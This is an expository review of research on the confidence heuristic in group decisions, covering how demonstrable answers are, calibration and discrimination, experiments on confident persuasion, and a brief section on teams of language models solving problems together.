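# The confidence heuristic in groups when correct answers cannot be demonstrated

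## What does it mean for a correct answer to be demonstrable?

A correct answer is demonstrable to the extent that a group member who has it can show the others, during the discussion, that it is correct. How much a group needs the confidence heuristic depends mainly on demonstrability. The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence in a claim as evidence that the speaker is knowledgeable and right. Because of this habit, groups that have to agree on one answer often choose the answer of whichever member sounds surest.

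One of the puzzles that Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave participants in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) was the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. A group member who has worked this out can show the others the arithmetic. A five-cent ball and a $1.05 bat differ by a dollar and total $1.10, whereas a ten-cent ball would need a $1.10 bat, for a total of $1.20. The others can check this even if she mumbles or they doubt that she is good at arithmetic.

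The second group has to estimate next year's inflation. Suppose one member correctly predicts 2.4% and another predicts 3.8%. The first member can discuss wages, energy prices and what the central bank is likely to do, and the others can check her facts, but she can't yet prove that 2.4% is right and 3.8% is wrong. The others have to decide how far to trust her estimate.

### The four conditions

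The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986 what has to hold before a group can count an answer as demonstrable. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, a review of research on how groups think, describe the conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. In plain words:

1. The members agree on a verbal or mathematical system for getting to the answer.
2. They have enough information to derive the answer within that system.
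3. The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise the correct answer when someone proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

The bat-and-ball group meets all four conditions, since everyone accepts arithmetic, the puzzle contains every number it needs, and checking an answer takes ten seconds.

Without an agreed system, a sound derivation doesn't compel anyone to accept its conclusion. If one economist reasons about inflation from the money supply and another from unemployment, they can reach different answers by applying their own methods correctly, and neither has a reason to give way. They are then left to argue about which method to use, which neither can settle with a proof.

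A group can agree on how to work out an answer and still lack the information needed to demonstrate it. For example, next year's inflation depends on harvests, wars and interest-rate decisions that have not happened yet. A member may well have a hunch that turns out to be right, but the others would find it hard to tell it from a worse one.

Whether a correct answer is demonstrable depends on the question, the group and the occasion. A mathematician can prove a theorem to her colleagues but not to the city council, because the council members can't follow the proof.

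The condition on the speaker can fail in more ways than the others. She may be right without knowing why. Trouche and colleagues point out that some people pick the correct option on a multiple-choice problem by luck, and so have no reasoning to demonstrate. With numerical estimates, Stern (2017) notes, even the best estimator in a group may struggle to show the others how good her estimate is. The speaker may also care about something else more than getting the right answer. Meikle, a researcher quoted in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (University of Kansas, 2022), gives the example of someone who wants the right answer but wants even more to please the boss. Levine and Smith list other motives, including the wish to impress, to win a conflict and to keep on good terms with people. In a hospital emergency, there may be no time to demonstrate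 the answer.

Researchers know less than one might expect about how often members with the correct answer explain it to the others. Aramovich and Larson (2013) note in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few studies have observed group discussions, so the usual account, in which the member who is right shows the others how to solve the problem, is largely inferred from results. According to Trouche and colleagues, some people in Aramovich and Larson's data were the only ones in their group with the right answer, but were not very sure of it and kept quiet.

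The conditions also best fit a group that meets to solve one problem with one answer. Meikle's paper with Bryan Bonner and others, *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, argues that they fit standing teams less well, because members differ in expertise and the work has many parts. A product team may be able to demonstrate that a component will overheat but not that customers will want the product.

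### From intellective to judgmental tasks

Laughlin had already distinguished intellective from judgmental group tasks in 1980. An intellective task has an answer that a member can demonstrate within a shared verbal or mathematical system. A judgmental task has an answer that nobody can demonstrate to the group at the time, whether or not a correct answer exists. Tasks vary in how demonstrable their answers are, because the conditions for demonstrability can be met to different degrees. According to Levine and Smith, researchers broadly agree on the ends of the range. Algebra, puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi and "Eureka" problems, whose solution looks obvious once someone says it, are near the top for demonstrability. Mock jury verdicts, matters of attitude and dilemmas about how much risk to take are near the bottom.

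Rule induction, in which a group sees examples and has to find the rule that produced them, falls between tasks whose correct answers can be demonstrated and tasks whose answers cannot. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working alone. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that could not be right, but only as well as the second best at finding the correct rule. This is unsurprising because one counterexample is enough to demonstrate that a rule is wrong, but a correct rule can be only partly demonstrated, since other rules may also fit all the examples so far.

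How clearly an answer can be shown to be correct affects what group members can rely on. On some reasoning problems, a good argument is more persuasive than a speaker's confidence. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, an experimental paper on the confidence heuristic, confidence should matter most on judgmental tasks, where arguments are hard to construct. Demonstrability also affects how far we can generalize from groups' successes. Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, reports that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals do, but the book concentrates on tasks with demonstrably correct solutions.

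### Truth wins, if the listeners can recognise it

If all four conditions hold, a group adopts the correct answer whenever at least one member has it, a pattern called "truth wins." For example, if each person has an 18% chance of solving a puzzle alone, a group of five contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − 0.18)⁵, so under truth wins it succeeds about 63% of the time. If the same five people took a majority vote without talking, they would be right about 4% of the time.

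Real groups sometimes improve by about this much. On the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, 10% to 20% of people succeed alone. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which 70% to 80% succeeded after discussing the puzzle in small groups.

Whether an answer is demonstrable depends on the listeners as well as on the member who has it. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011) presents a formal model of "truth wins" in which every member either knows the right answer or knows that they do not, so nobody has to be persuaded to give up a wrong one. But people who wrongly answer "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem put their confidence in it at above 80%, according to an earlier study that Trouche and colleagues cite. For truth to win among them, they have to give up an answer they believe, and they will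 do so only if they can see for themselves that five cents is correct.

Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, isolated this part of the process using two puzzles that people solve about equally rarely but that differ in how hard a solution is to check. In one, participants had to draw a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once, which you can check by tracing the route with a finger. The other was a strategy game in which players take turns moving through a network and lose if they get stuck. Participants had to find the move that guarantees a win, and to check a move you have to think through every reply the opponent could make, and every reply to that. Fewer than one in five participants solved either puzzle. The researchers then showed each participant a correct solution and a wrong one, along with their own, and asked which to accept.

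| People who had failed to solve the puzzle | Route puzzle | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct solution | 88% | 36% |
| Rejected the wrong solution | 94% | 45% |

On the strategy game, these people did worse than chance, accepting the wrong move more often (55%) than the right one (36%). Both puzzles have a provably correct answer and show all the information on the screen, so both count as intellective by the usual definition. But only the other puzzle's answer is demonstrable to the people who need convincing.

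Each extra member makes it more likely that somebody in the group has the solution. But if the average member judges solutions correctly less than half the time, each extra member also makes it less likely that a majority will back the right one. A larger group's success therefore depends heavily on how well the members who can't solve the problem judge solutions. Amir and colleagues calculate that if a share *s* of people can solve the problem, and solvers always judge correctly, non-solvers must judge correctly more than (0.5 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of the time for the average to exceed half. With *s* at 18%, that threshold is 39%. In simulations based on the measured rates, performance on the route puzzle kept improving with group size, while performance on the strategy game peaked at twelve members and then fell. Because the groups were simulated, nobody could explain a move, and a patient explanation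 might well have worked better than a bare solution on a screen.

Groups of AI models face the same obstacle, and researchers can measure it more directly there. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had teams of three language models discuss test problems. They compared the teams with a truth-wins benchmark, which counts a problem as solved if any member solved it alone. On mathematics and physics, the teams solved 66.7% of the problems, above the benchmark of 59.0%, because they sometimes put together a solution that no member had found alone. On tests of knowledge and logic, the discussions produced at least one correct candidate for 87.9% of the problems, but the teams chose a correct final answer for only 72.8%, below the benchmark of 79.6%.

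To test whether demonstrability explained the difference, the researchers gave ten outside models pairs of written solutions, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often they chose the right one. Across eight benchmarks, the more often these judges chose correctly, the more the team improved on its strongest member (a rank correlation of 0.90). The correlation is strong, but nobody has yet made the same task more or less demonstrable to see whether the gains change too.

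A member with the correct answer sometimes needs another member's support to convince the group. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) studied groups of language models on three reasoning tasks. Groups ended up correct 21.6% of the time when one member had the right answer at the start, and 78.4% of the time when two did. This pattern is called "truth-supported wins", and it is roughly what one would expect when an argument is somewhat persuasive but cannot settle the question on its own.

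### Shown now, scored later, never scored

"Judgmental" covers both questions whose answers can be checked later and questions whose answers are never checked. Unlike the price of the ball, next year's inflation can't be demonstrated now, but the statistics office will eventually publish a figure that shows whether a forecast of 2.4% was close. Many diagnoses are also settled later, by a biopsy or the course of the illness. But after a jury convicts and the case closes, the jurors usually never find out whether they were right.

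The jury's question still has a correct answer, since the defendant either fired the gun or did not. Levine and Smith describe success on judgmental tasks as reaching consensus. That is a fair description of what a jury has to do, but a unanimous jury can be wrong. Amir and colleagues put the point better when they say that a jury may lack the information to determine the truth while it is deciding. Some other questions that nobody scores may have no correct answer at all, such as whether a town should build a museum or a swimming pool, and it is a mistake to treat the jury's question as one of them.

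Whether an answer can be scored later matters in practice because scores give a speaker a track record. A group cannot check this year's forecast yet, but it can look up how accurate the forecaster was over the last ten years and how sure she sounded each time. For questions that are never scored, the best available substitute is her record on similar questions that were. Laboratory studies often avoid this problem by using general-knowledge questions, whose answers participants cannot prove to one another but the experimenter can score.

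### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

We can use a source's record to judge how much attention its confidence deserves, and that confidence can fall short in more than one way. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo answer the same ten questions, each with four options. They choose the same options and so get the same six right. They differ only in how confident they say they are.

| Answer | Correct? | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
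|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | yes | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | yes | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 6 | yes | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | no | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 8 | no | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 9 | no | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | no | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| Average when right | | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| Average when wrong | | 60% | 50% | 90% |

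Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are correct. If they are perfectly calibrated, 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are true. Ann is perfectly calibrated because she says 60% every time and is right six times in ten. Ben is also perfectly calibrated because he gets four of his five 80% answers and two of his five 40% answers right.

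Discrimination is how much more confident a source is in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Ann's 60% accurately summarizes her record, but because she has no discrimination, it doesn't help a group decide which of her answers to double-check. Ben's numbers do help with that, although they would still mislead the group on question 7.

Overconfidence is stated confidence that exceeds the share of answers that are correct. Cleo's stated confidence averages 96% and she gets 60% of her answers right, so she is overconfident by 36 points. Yet she discriminates better than either of the others, because she gave all her wrong answers lower confidence than her right ones. A listener who takes her at her word will accept four wrong answers, unless they have learned from her record that she is wrong when she says "90%".

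Ten answers are enough to illustrate the definition of calibration, but far too few to judge whether a real person is calibrated. Someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run will get exactly six out of ten only about a quarter of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often look miscalibrated over ten answers.

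## What is the confidence heuristic, and when is it reasonable?

The confidence heuristic is the practice of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of how much she knows. Groups often have no record of how her earlier claims turned out, so her confidence may be the best clue they have. Relying on it is reasonable if she tends to sound surer when she is right than when she is wrong. Otherwise, the heuristic is useless or misleading.

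In the confidence heuristic, knowledge makes a speaker confident, and her confidence makes her persuasive. Listeners can control only the second step, how much her confidence persuades them. Whether it leads them to the right answer depends on whether her confidence comes from knowledge, which they usually can't see.

### Where the idea comes from

Thomas and McFadyen, who named the heuristic in 1995, derived it from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They considered two people who want the same thing but know different amounts about how to get it. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* gives the example of two friends choosing between a Thai restaurant and an Italian one. One has heard from her sister, who has eaten at both, that the Thai restaurant is much better. The other knows nothing about them. Both would enjoy the Thai restaurant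 more, but they would rather eat together at the Italian one than fail to agree and miss dinner. The friend who knows nothing should therefore go along with the one who sounds sure, even if the confident friend never mentions her sister.

The model assumes that people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and that listeners find more confident claims more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen proved that if people behave this way, pairs with common interests reliably reach the best joint decision. Wesson (2005) explains in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* that Thomas and McFadyen had in mind information that people can't simply show each other, so they have to convey how good it is by the way they argue.

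Following the surer partner makes sense when both people are well calibrated and have separate evidence. Suppose a rise and a fall in inflation seem equally likely before either person sees any evidence. One person's evidence then makes them 80% sure of a rise, which is odds of 4 to 1. The other's makes them 65% sure of a fall, which is odds of about 1.86 to 1. Dividing 4 by 1.86 combines the evidence and gives odds of about 2.15 to 1, or 68%, in favour of a rise. The pair would make the same choice whether they pooled their evidence or followed the surer person.

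This doesn't carry over to larger groups. Suppose one member is 80% sure of a rise, and two others, each with evidence of their own, are 70% sure of a fall. The two members' combined odds of a fall are about 5.4 to 1, which outweigh the first member's 4 to 1 odds of a rise, so a fall is the better bet, at 58%. A group that followed its most confident member would bet on the less likely outcome, even though everybody spoke honestly.

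Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, arrived at the same idea from experiments, apparently without knowing of the earlier model. They asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. If one adviser gives a stock a 70% chance of rising, the other gives it 90%, and it rises, both have predicted the direction correctly. The students still tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that, with 24 fictional stocks, two thirds of the participants would rather hire that adviser.

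The students' other ratings help explain why. In two of the experiments, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were. In one, it also affected how many correct predictions the students thought the advisers had made. Both impressions were related to which adviser the students preferred.

Trusting the more confident speaker helps the two partners Thomas and McFadyen described, but it led people in Price and Stone's research to choose the worse-calibrated adviser. The difference is that the restaurant-goer's confidence comes from her sister's report, while the overconfident adviser's extra confidence isn't based on any extra knowledge.

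### How much a confident tone should count

Suppose Dana makes 200 claims and 100 of them are right. She sounds sure about 80 of the right claims and 40 of the wrong ones, so 80 of the 120 claims she sounds sure about, or 67%, are right. Eli also gets 100 of his 200 claims right, but he sounds sure about 90 of the right ones and 85 of the wrong ones, so only 90 of the 175 claims he sounds sure about, or 51%, are right.

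| | Sounds sure when right | Sounds sure when wrong | Chance of being right if sure | Chance of being right if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Eli | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |

The general rule is:

odds after hearing a confident claim = odds before × (share of right claims made confidently ÷ share of wrong claims made confidently)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Dana's is 2 and Eli's is about 1.06. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

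Eli sounds sure about more of his right answers than Dana does about hers, so a listener who remembers only his successes would rate him above her. But listeners can learn almost nothing from his confidence, because he sounds almost as sure when he is wrong. They would learn more from his rare moments of doubt, when the chance that he is right is 40% rather than his overall 50%.

Listeners also have to consider how plausible the claim was to begin with. If only one in five claims of a certain kind is right, the odds that one is right start at 1 to 4. When Dana sounds sure, those odds double to 1 to 2, so she is still wrong two times in three.

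Groups often have to choose between two people who disagree. Suppose two people with Dana's habits give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and neither one's tone affects the other's. If only one sounds sure, that person is right 86% of the time, because a right speaker who sounds sure facing a wrong one who doesn't (0.8 × 0.6) is six times as common as the reverse (0.4 × 0.2). If two people with Eli's habits disagree and only one sounds sure, that person is right 61% of the time. In 78% of their disagreements, they sound equally sure, so the heuristic gives the group no way to choose.

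### Pairs who had unequal evidence

In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues reported what they describe as the first experiments on both links together. In the first, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect. Both members of a pair saw the same nine photographs, and each also had an E-FIT, a composite face made with software that British police use. On the main trials, one member's E-FIT closely resembled one photograph and the other's resembled none. To disguise this, the researchers mixed in trials where both members' E-FITs were equally good or equally poor.

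The two members could talk for up to two minutes but couldn't see each other's E-FIT. Each then wrote down an answer. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces. These payments rewarded agreement and gave neither member a reason to bluff.

In the second experiment, 41 pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. The members of each pair did not know that they had different targets. One member's target was close in size to one of the two shapes, while the other's was midway between them. The third experiment used the same task with 39 pairs, some of whom talked face to face while the others sat in separate rooms and typed messages.

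| Task | Member with strong evidence prevailed | Member with weak evidence prevailed | Average confidence, strong evidence | Average confidence, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 61% | 32% | 70 | 57 |
| Shapes, face to face | 86% | 8% | 84 | 68 |
| Shapes, face to face or by text | 85% | 10% | 82 | 71 |

The two members chose different answers on the remaining trials, about 6% or 7% in each experiment. Members rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after the discussion, so the less-informed members had probably already gained some confidence from their partners.

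The researchers had tested other participants alone to estimate what people would have chosen without talking. Among people with a poor E-FIT, those working alone picked the right face 7% of the time, compared with 60% for those who could talk to a better-informed partner. With the shapes, people working alone were right 91% of the time with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence. If one person with each kind of evidence had chosen separately, both would have been right on about 48% of trials, compared with 86% for the pairs who talked.

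The 32% figure for faces probably overstates how often a poorly informed member won the argument, because the researchers counted agreement on any wrong face as a win for the member with weak evidence. Even people with a good E-FIT missed the right face 27% of the time when working alone, and some of them will have led their partners to a wrong one.

Pulford and her colleagues think the heuristic worked better with shapes than with faces because there was less to discuss. With faces, people compared eyebrows, ears and even an earring, and many ran out of time, whereas it is hard to explain why one shape looks bigger than another. This explanation may well be right, but the shape task was also easier. It had two options instead of nine, and people with strong evidence more often got the answer right. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the heuristic worked better because people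 had fewer arguments to make or because the task was easier.

The researchers expected people to do better face to face, where they could see expressions and hear tone of voice, but found no significant difference between talking and typing. With only 39 pairs, they could have missed a modest difference, but the heuristic can clearly work without vocal or visual cues. The typed conversations were usually very short and seldom mentioned confidence explicitly.

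The better-informed member typically proposed an answer first. Members with strong evidence did so on 73% of trials, compared with 27% for those with weak evidence. People who spoke first without proposing an answer were often asking their partner what to choose. Members who proposed an answer first more often also tended to prevail more often, whether their evidence was strong (a correlation of 0.40) or weak (0.43). However, the experimenters didn't tell members when to speak, so these correlations don't prove that proposing first persuaded their partners.

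The pairs did well under conditions that favoured the heuristic. The researchers made one member more confident by giving that member better evidence, so confidence and knowledge went together. The payments also rewarded members for being honest. The 86% is therefore a good estimate of what the heuristic can do when confidence comes from real evidence, but not of how often the best-informed person prevails in an ordinary meeting. The design also doesn't show how much of the persuasion came from confidence itself, since the member with strong evidence could offer better reasons too, at least with the faces. Price and Stone's experiments are better evidence of the effect of confidence itself because they varied the advisers' confidence separately from their accuracy, but their students were choosing between imaginary advisers.

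### Who persuades, and who is persuaded

Karmarkar and Tormala argued in 2010 that the effect of confidence depends on the speaker's expertise. In their experiments, non-experts had more influence when they sounded certain, while experts had more when they sounded uncertain. They suggested that people take more interest when a speaker's tone doesn't match their expertise. If this is right, a group will tend to discount its experts when they sound most certain.

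Other researchers later repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results were in. They did not find the original pattern. Experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.52), whereas this difference should have been negative if experts gained from doubt. For non-experts, the difference was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

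Certainty increased persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations overall, a small effect. A randomly chosen person who had read the certain recommendation would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who had read the uncertain one about 55% of the time. The replication supports the confidence heuristic over the rival claim, but it suggests that a confident tone is only a mild advantage when people have a written recommendation to consider.

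Some listeners seem to rate advisers lower for being too sure. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. This pattern is sensible, since a forecaster who claims to be 99% sure of next year's inflation has probably not understood how hard it is to predict. However, in one of Price and Stone's experiments, students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly.

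Wesson found that people relied more on the confidence heuristic as they became less sure of their own answers. Likewise, in the two experiments of *Own and others’ confidence in social information use*, participants could revise their estimates after seeing other people's, and the others' confidence swayed them most when their own was low. This is reasonable up to a point, because someone with little evidence has less to lose by following someone else. But these participants had no information about how accurate the others were, and anyone who wants to influence unsure people can exploit the heuristic by projecting confidence.

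### When the heuristic fails

The heuristic fails when the speaker and the listener want different things, when speakers inflate their confidence, and when confidence is unrelated to knowledge.

A used-car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer does, but the buyer would be foolish to trust the dealer's confidence. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) created a similar conflict of interest with the shapes task. The members of a pair could win £30 each if both chose the right shape and £20 each if both chose the wrong one. But if only one of them was right, that person could win £60 and leave the other with £10 or nothing. Members with strong evidence wrote down the right shape on 97% of trials but gave it as their last spoken answer on only 91%, so some of them were evidently lying. Their partners ended up with the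 right answer on 74% of trials.

The researchers also treat it as a deceptive signal when the better-informed member let the other propose an answer first, which happened on 31% of trials. This is weaker evidence of deception than it seems, because in the 2018 experiment that compared talking with typing, members with strong evidence also failed to propose first on 27% of trials, even though they had nothing to gain by holding back.

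Conflict also hurts honest speakers. When the better-informed member began by proposing the right shape, the partner still wrote down the wrong one about a fifth of the time, apparently out of distrust. A listener who ignores confidence altogether avoids being fooled by it but also misses good advice.

People can deceive others by sounding either more or less confident than they are. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had participants make statements about how well they had done on an IQ test before deciding whether to enter a contest that the higher scorer would win. Men overstated their confidence when they had an incentive to deter an opponent from entering, and both men and women understated it when they had an incentive to encourage one to enter.

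Speakers may also inflate their confidence when everyone wants the right answer. According to Wesson, Thomas and McFadyen recognised that someone who knows of the norm can exploit it by arguing confidently from poor information. This may work for a while and then damage the speaker's reputation, since listeners often trust a source less once they learn of its errors. But if the errors take years to come out, or never do, the speaker's reputation may never suffer. Advisers have a financial reason to sound surer than they should if their clients choose as Price and Stone's students did. Other speakers lack self-confidence and sound less sure than their information warrants, which also makes comparing speakers' confidence less reliable.

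Inflating confidence does most harm when only some members do it. If everyone adds ten points to their confidence, the best-informed member still sounds surest. But suppose Dana and Eli disagree on a yes-or-no question and both sound sure. Dana is right 65% of the time in such cases, because she is much less likely than Eli to sound sure about something false. A group that judges by tone alone will treat their answers as equally likely to be right. To recognize Dana's advantage, it would need to know how sure each of them had sounded in the past when they were wrong.

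Confidence can also be unrelated to knowledge even when nobody is exaggerating on purpose. In the 2018 experiment with typed messages, when participants had weak evidence, those who were more dominant and those who were less open to new experience were more persuasive, although neither trait helped them judge which shape was closer in size.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to what people know. In the pilot study for the shapes task, people with weak evidence were right 53% of the time, about the same as chance, yet their confidence averaged about 74%. They were even slightly more confident when they were wrong (76%) than when they were right (72%). With strong evidence, people's confidence averaged 88% when they were right and 67% when they were wrong. Comparing confidence helped the pairs because one member usually had useful evidence. It would not help two people who were both guessing.

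## Do confident members sway groups more when nothing can be demonstrated?

The evidence doesn't show that confidence has more influence on judgmental tasks, where nobody can prove an answer, than on tasks with demonstrable answers. One well-known experiment found that it had less. There is better support for the claim that groups find it harder to reject a confident wrong answer when nobody can demonstrate the right one.

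### An awkward result

Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, gave pairs and groups of five some problems that were more judgmental and others that were more intellective. Members rated their confidence numerically, and the researchers measured how often the group adopted the most confident member's answer. The percentages below come from Wesson, and the counts for easy mathematics problems come from Trouche and colleagues.

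| How often the group adopted its most confident member's answer | When that member was right | When that member was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 62% |
| Groups of five | 85% | 40% |
| Pairs, easy mathematics only | 24 of 24 | 7 of 12 |

Members adopted the most confident member's answer less often when it was wrong than when it was right, particularly in groups of five. If they had attended only to confidence, they would have adopted right and wrong answers equally often. Part of this difference may be unrelated to how well members judged the arguments. When the most confident member is right, the problem is often easy, so the others are likely to have the same answer already. A confident member who is wrong also has to persuade four people in a group of five, but only one in a pair.

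Even on easy mathematics problems, which are about as intellective as problems get, more than half of the pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer. Across the range of tasks, Zarnoth and Sniezek found that confidence predicted influence most strongly on the intellective ones. They also found that confident members had more influence than their accuracy alone could explain.

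The 7 of 12 is weak evidence that confidence prevails over argument. We know that the more confident member of each pair was wrong, but we don't know that the other member was right. If both were wrong, the pair had no correct solution to demonstrate, so choosing the more confident member's answer doesn't show that confidence overcame a good argument. The sample is also very small, and with only twelve pairs, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

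The 24 of 24 figure has a different problem. If two people start with the same answer and keep it, the pair counts as adopting the more confident member's answer, even though neither persuaded the other. To measure how much confidence persuades, we need to look only at pairs who initially disagreed.

Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied pairs on two tasks that he did not regard as intellective. In the first, 40 pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, first separately and then together. Partners started with the same answer on 67% of trials and always kept it. When they disagreed, they chose the more confident partner's answer 58% of the time, excluding ties. In the second, another 40 pairs answered true-or-false questions about geography, such as whether Hamburg is west of Casablanca, and chose the more confident partner's answer in 65%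 of disagreements.

These advantages are modest, since chance alone would produce 50%. But if we include the trials on which the partners already agreed about the lines, the more confident partner's answer became the joint answer about 86% of the time, the same as the overall rate for Zarnoth and Sniezek's easy mathematics problems (31 of 36). The adoption rate can therefore be high even when confidence has only a small effect on disagreements. Pairs probably agree more often on easy mathematics than on harder or vaguer questions, which would raise the adoption rate for mathematics even if confidence persuaded nobody.

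### Confidence affects who speaks

Aramovich and Larson used problems similar to Zarnoth and Sniezek's and reached much the same conclusion. According to Trouche and colleagues, Aramovich and Larson found that people who were right tended to be more confident, but that during discussion the answers members favoured depended more on confidence than on correctness.

One reason, mentioned earlier, was that unsure members stayed silent when only they had the right answer. Suppose one member of a five-person group has correctly solved the bat-and-ball problem but suspects she has missed something. The other four all say the ball costs ten cents, so she says nothing. The group gives the wrong answer without hearing her argument, which the others might have accepted in seconds. Its most confident member appears to have prevailed over someone who was right, although nobody weighed his confidence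 against her argument.

A group can therefore lose a correct answer through low confidence even when its members are good at judging arguments. Telling people to pay less attention to a confident tone won't help if the person who is right stays silent, but asking everyone to write down an answer and a reason before the discussion might. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes that discussion seems to work best when members want the same outcome but disagree about something, and argue in an open-minded but somewhat adversarial way. The group loses that disagreement if the only member who disagrees keeps quiet.

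Confidence also helps people gain status. Others tend to see confident people as more competent, and may keep deferring to them even on questions those people know little about. Once a group has settled on whom to listen to, a lower-status member who challenges a wrong answer also has to overcome the reputation of the person who gave it. In the shape-judging experiment described earlier, the better-informed partner usually proposed an answer first, so confidence helped the person who knew more to be heard. If a group's most confident member is simply the most assertive, confidence would instead lead someone less informed to speak first.

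Groups vary in how well they see past these impressions. According to *Separating the confident from the correct* (2013), they often struggle to distinguish experts from members who stand out for other reasons. Wesson cites a 1993 study by Henry in which members identified the most accurate person in their group under uncertainty, but notes that groups can't always do this.

### Arguments without a confident speaker

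Trouche, Sander and Mercier wanted to know whether a good argument can persuade people without any signs of confidence. They chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter. If confidence had dominated there, it would probably have dominated on less clear-cut problems too. They acknowledge that success on these problems shows that people can judge arguments well, but not that they usually do.

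In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the bat-and-ball problem and two others, each with a tempting wrong answer. After each problem, the researchers handed them a printed argument that an earlier participant had given. The arguments contained no phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess", and the students had no voice or face to judge. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. Students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one.

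The arguments for the wrong answers were at some disadvantage, since people who get these problems right have often already considered the tempting answer and rejected it, so they learn nothing new from reading it. The 18 switches are therefore more informative than the 35 refusals. They show that a few printed lines from a stranger can often correct a mistake, although the arguments failed slightly more often than they succeeded.

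The second experiment used this puzzle:

*Linda has her eyes on Patrick, and Paul has his on Linda. Paul has a wife, while Patrick is single. Is anyone who is married looking at someone who isn't?*

The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

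Of the 166 online participants who gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading an argument for "yes". All but three of those 65 could then explain the correct answer. None of the 19 people who understood the puzzle from the start changed their minds.

People who were very sure of their wrong answer were no harder to convince. When the researchers split the 166 into halves by confidence, 36% of the less confident half switched, compared with 42% of the more confident half, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who rated their own reasons more highly switched more often than those who rated them lower (46% against 30%). Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was so simple that some people understood it immediately, before they could start defending their old answer. They say that other researchers need to repeat this result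 with different arguments and beliefs.

The researchers then checked whether people were following the logic. They changed the question so that the same people were looking at each other but "cannot be determined" was now correct. The argument for "yes" sounded much as it had before, but it was no longer valid. Only 1 of the 26 people with the right answer was persuaded by it. To make sure they hadn't chosen an unusually persuasive argument, the researchers also picked five arguments for the correct answer at random from those participants had written. These convinced 49% of the people who had been wrong.

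These experiments tested whether listeners stick with wrong answers they are confident in. They included no confident speaker, so they couldn't test whether such a speaker can persuade people despite a better argument. Testing that required groups of people talking to each other.

### When the person who was right was not the most confident

In the third experiment, students at the University of Neuchâtel answered the same puzzle alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed it in groups of three to five until they agreed. Of the 22 groups the researchers analysed, 11 had at least one member who had understood the puzzle before the discussion, and all 11 ended with the right answer. In five of them, a single member persuaded the others, who had all started with the same wrong answer.

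In 4 of these 11 groups, the member with the right answer was not the most confident, so following the most confident member would have led all four to a wrong answer. The researchers excluded one other group that rejected a member's correct answer, because the group had argued that some people, such as widowers, might be neither married nor unmarried. That is a sensible reason to exclude it, but it also shows that a demonstration works only if people agree on what the words mean.

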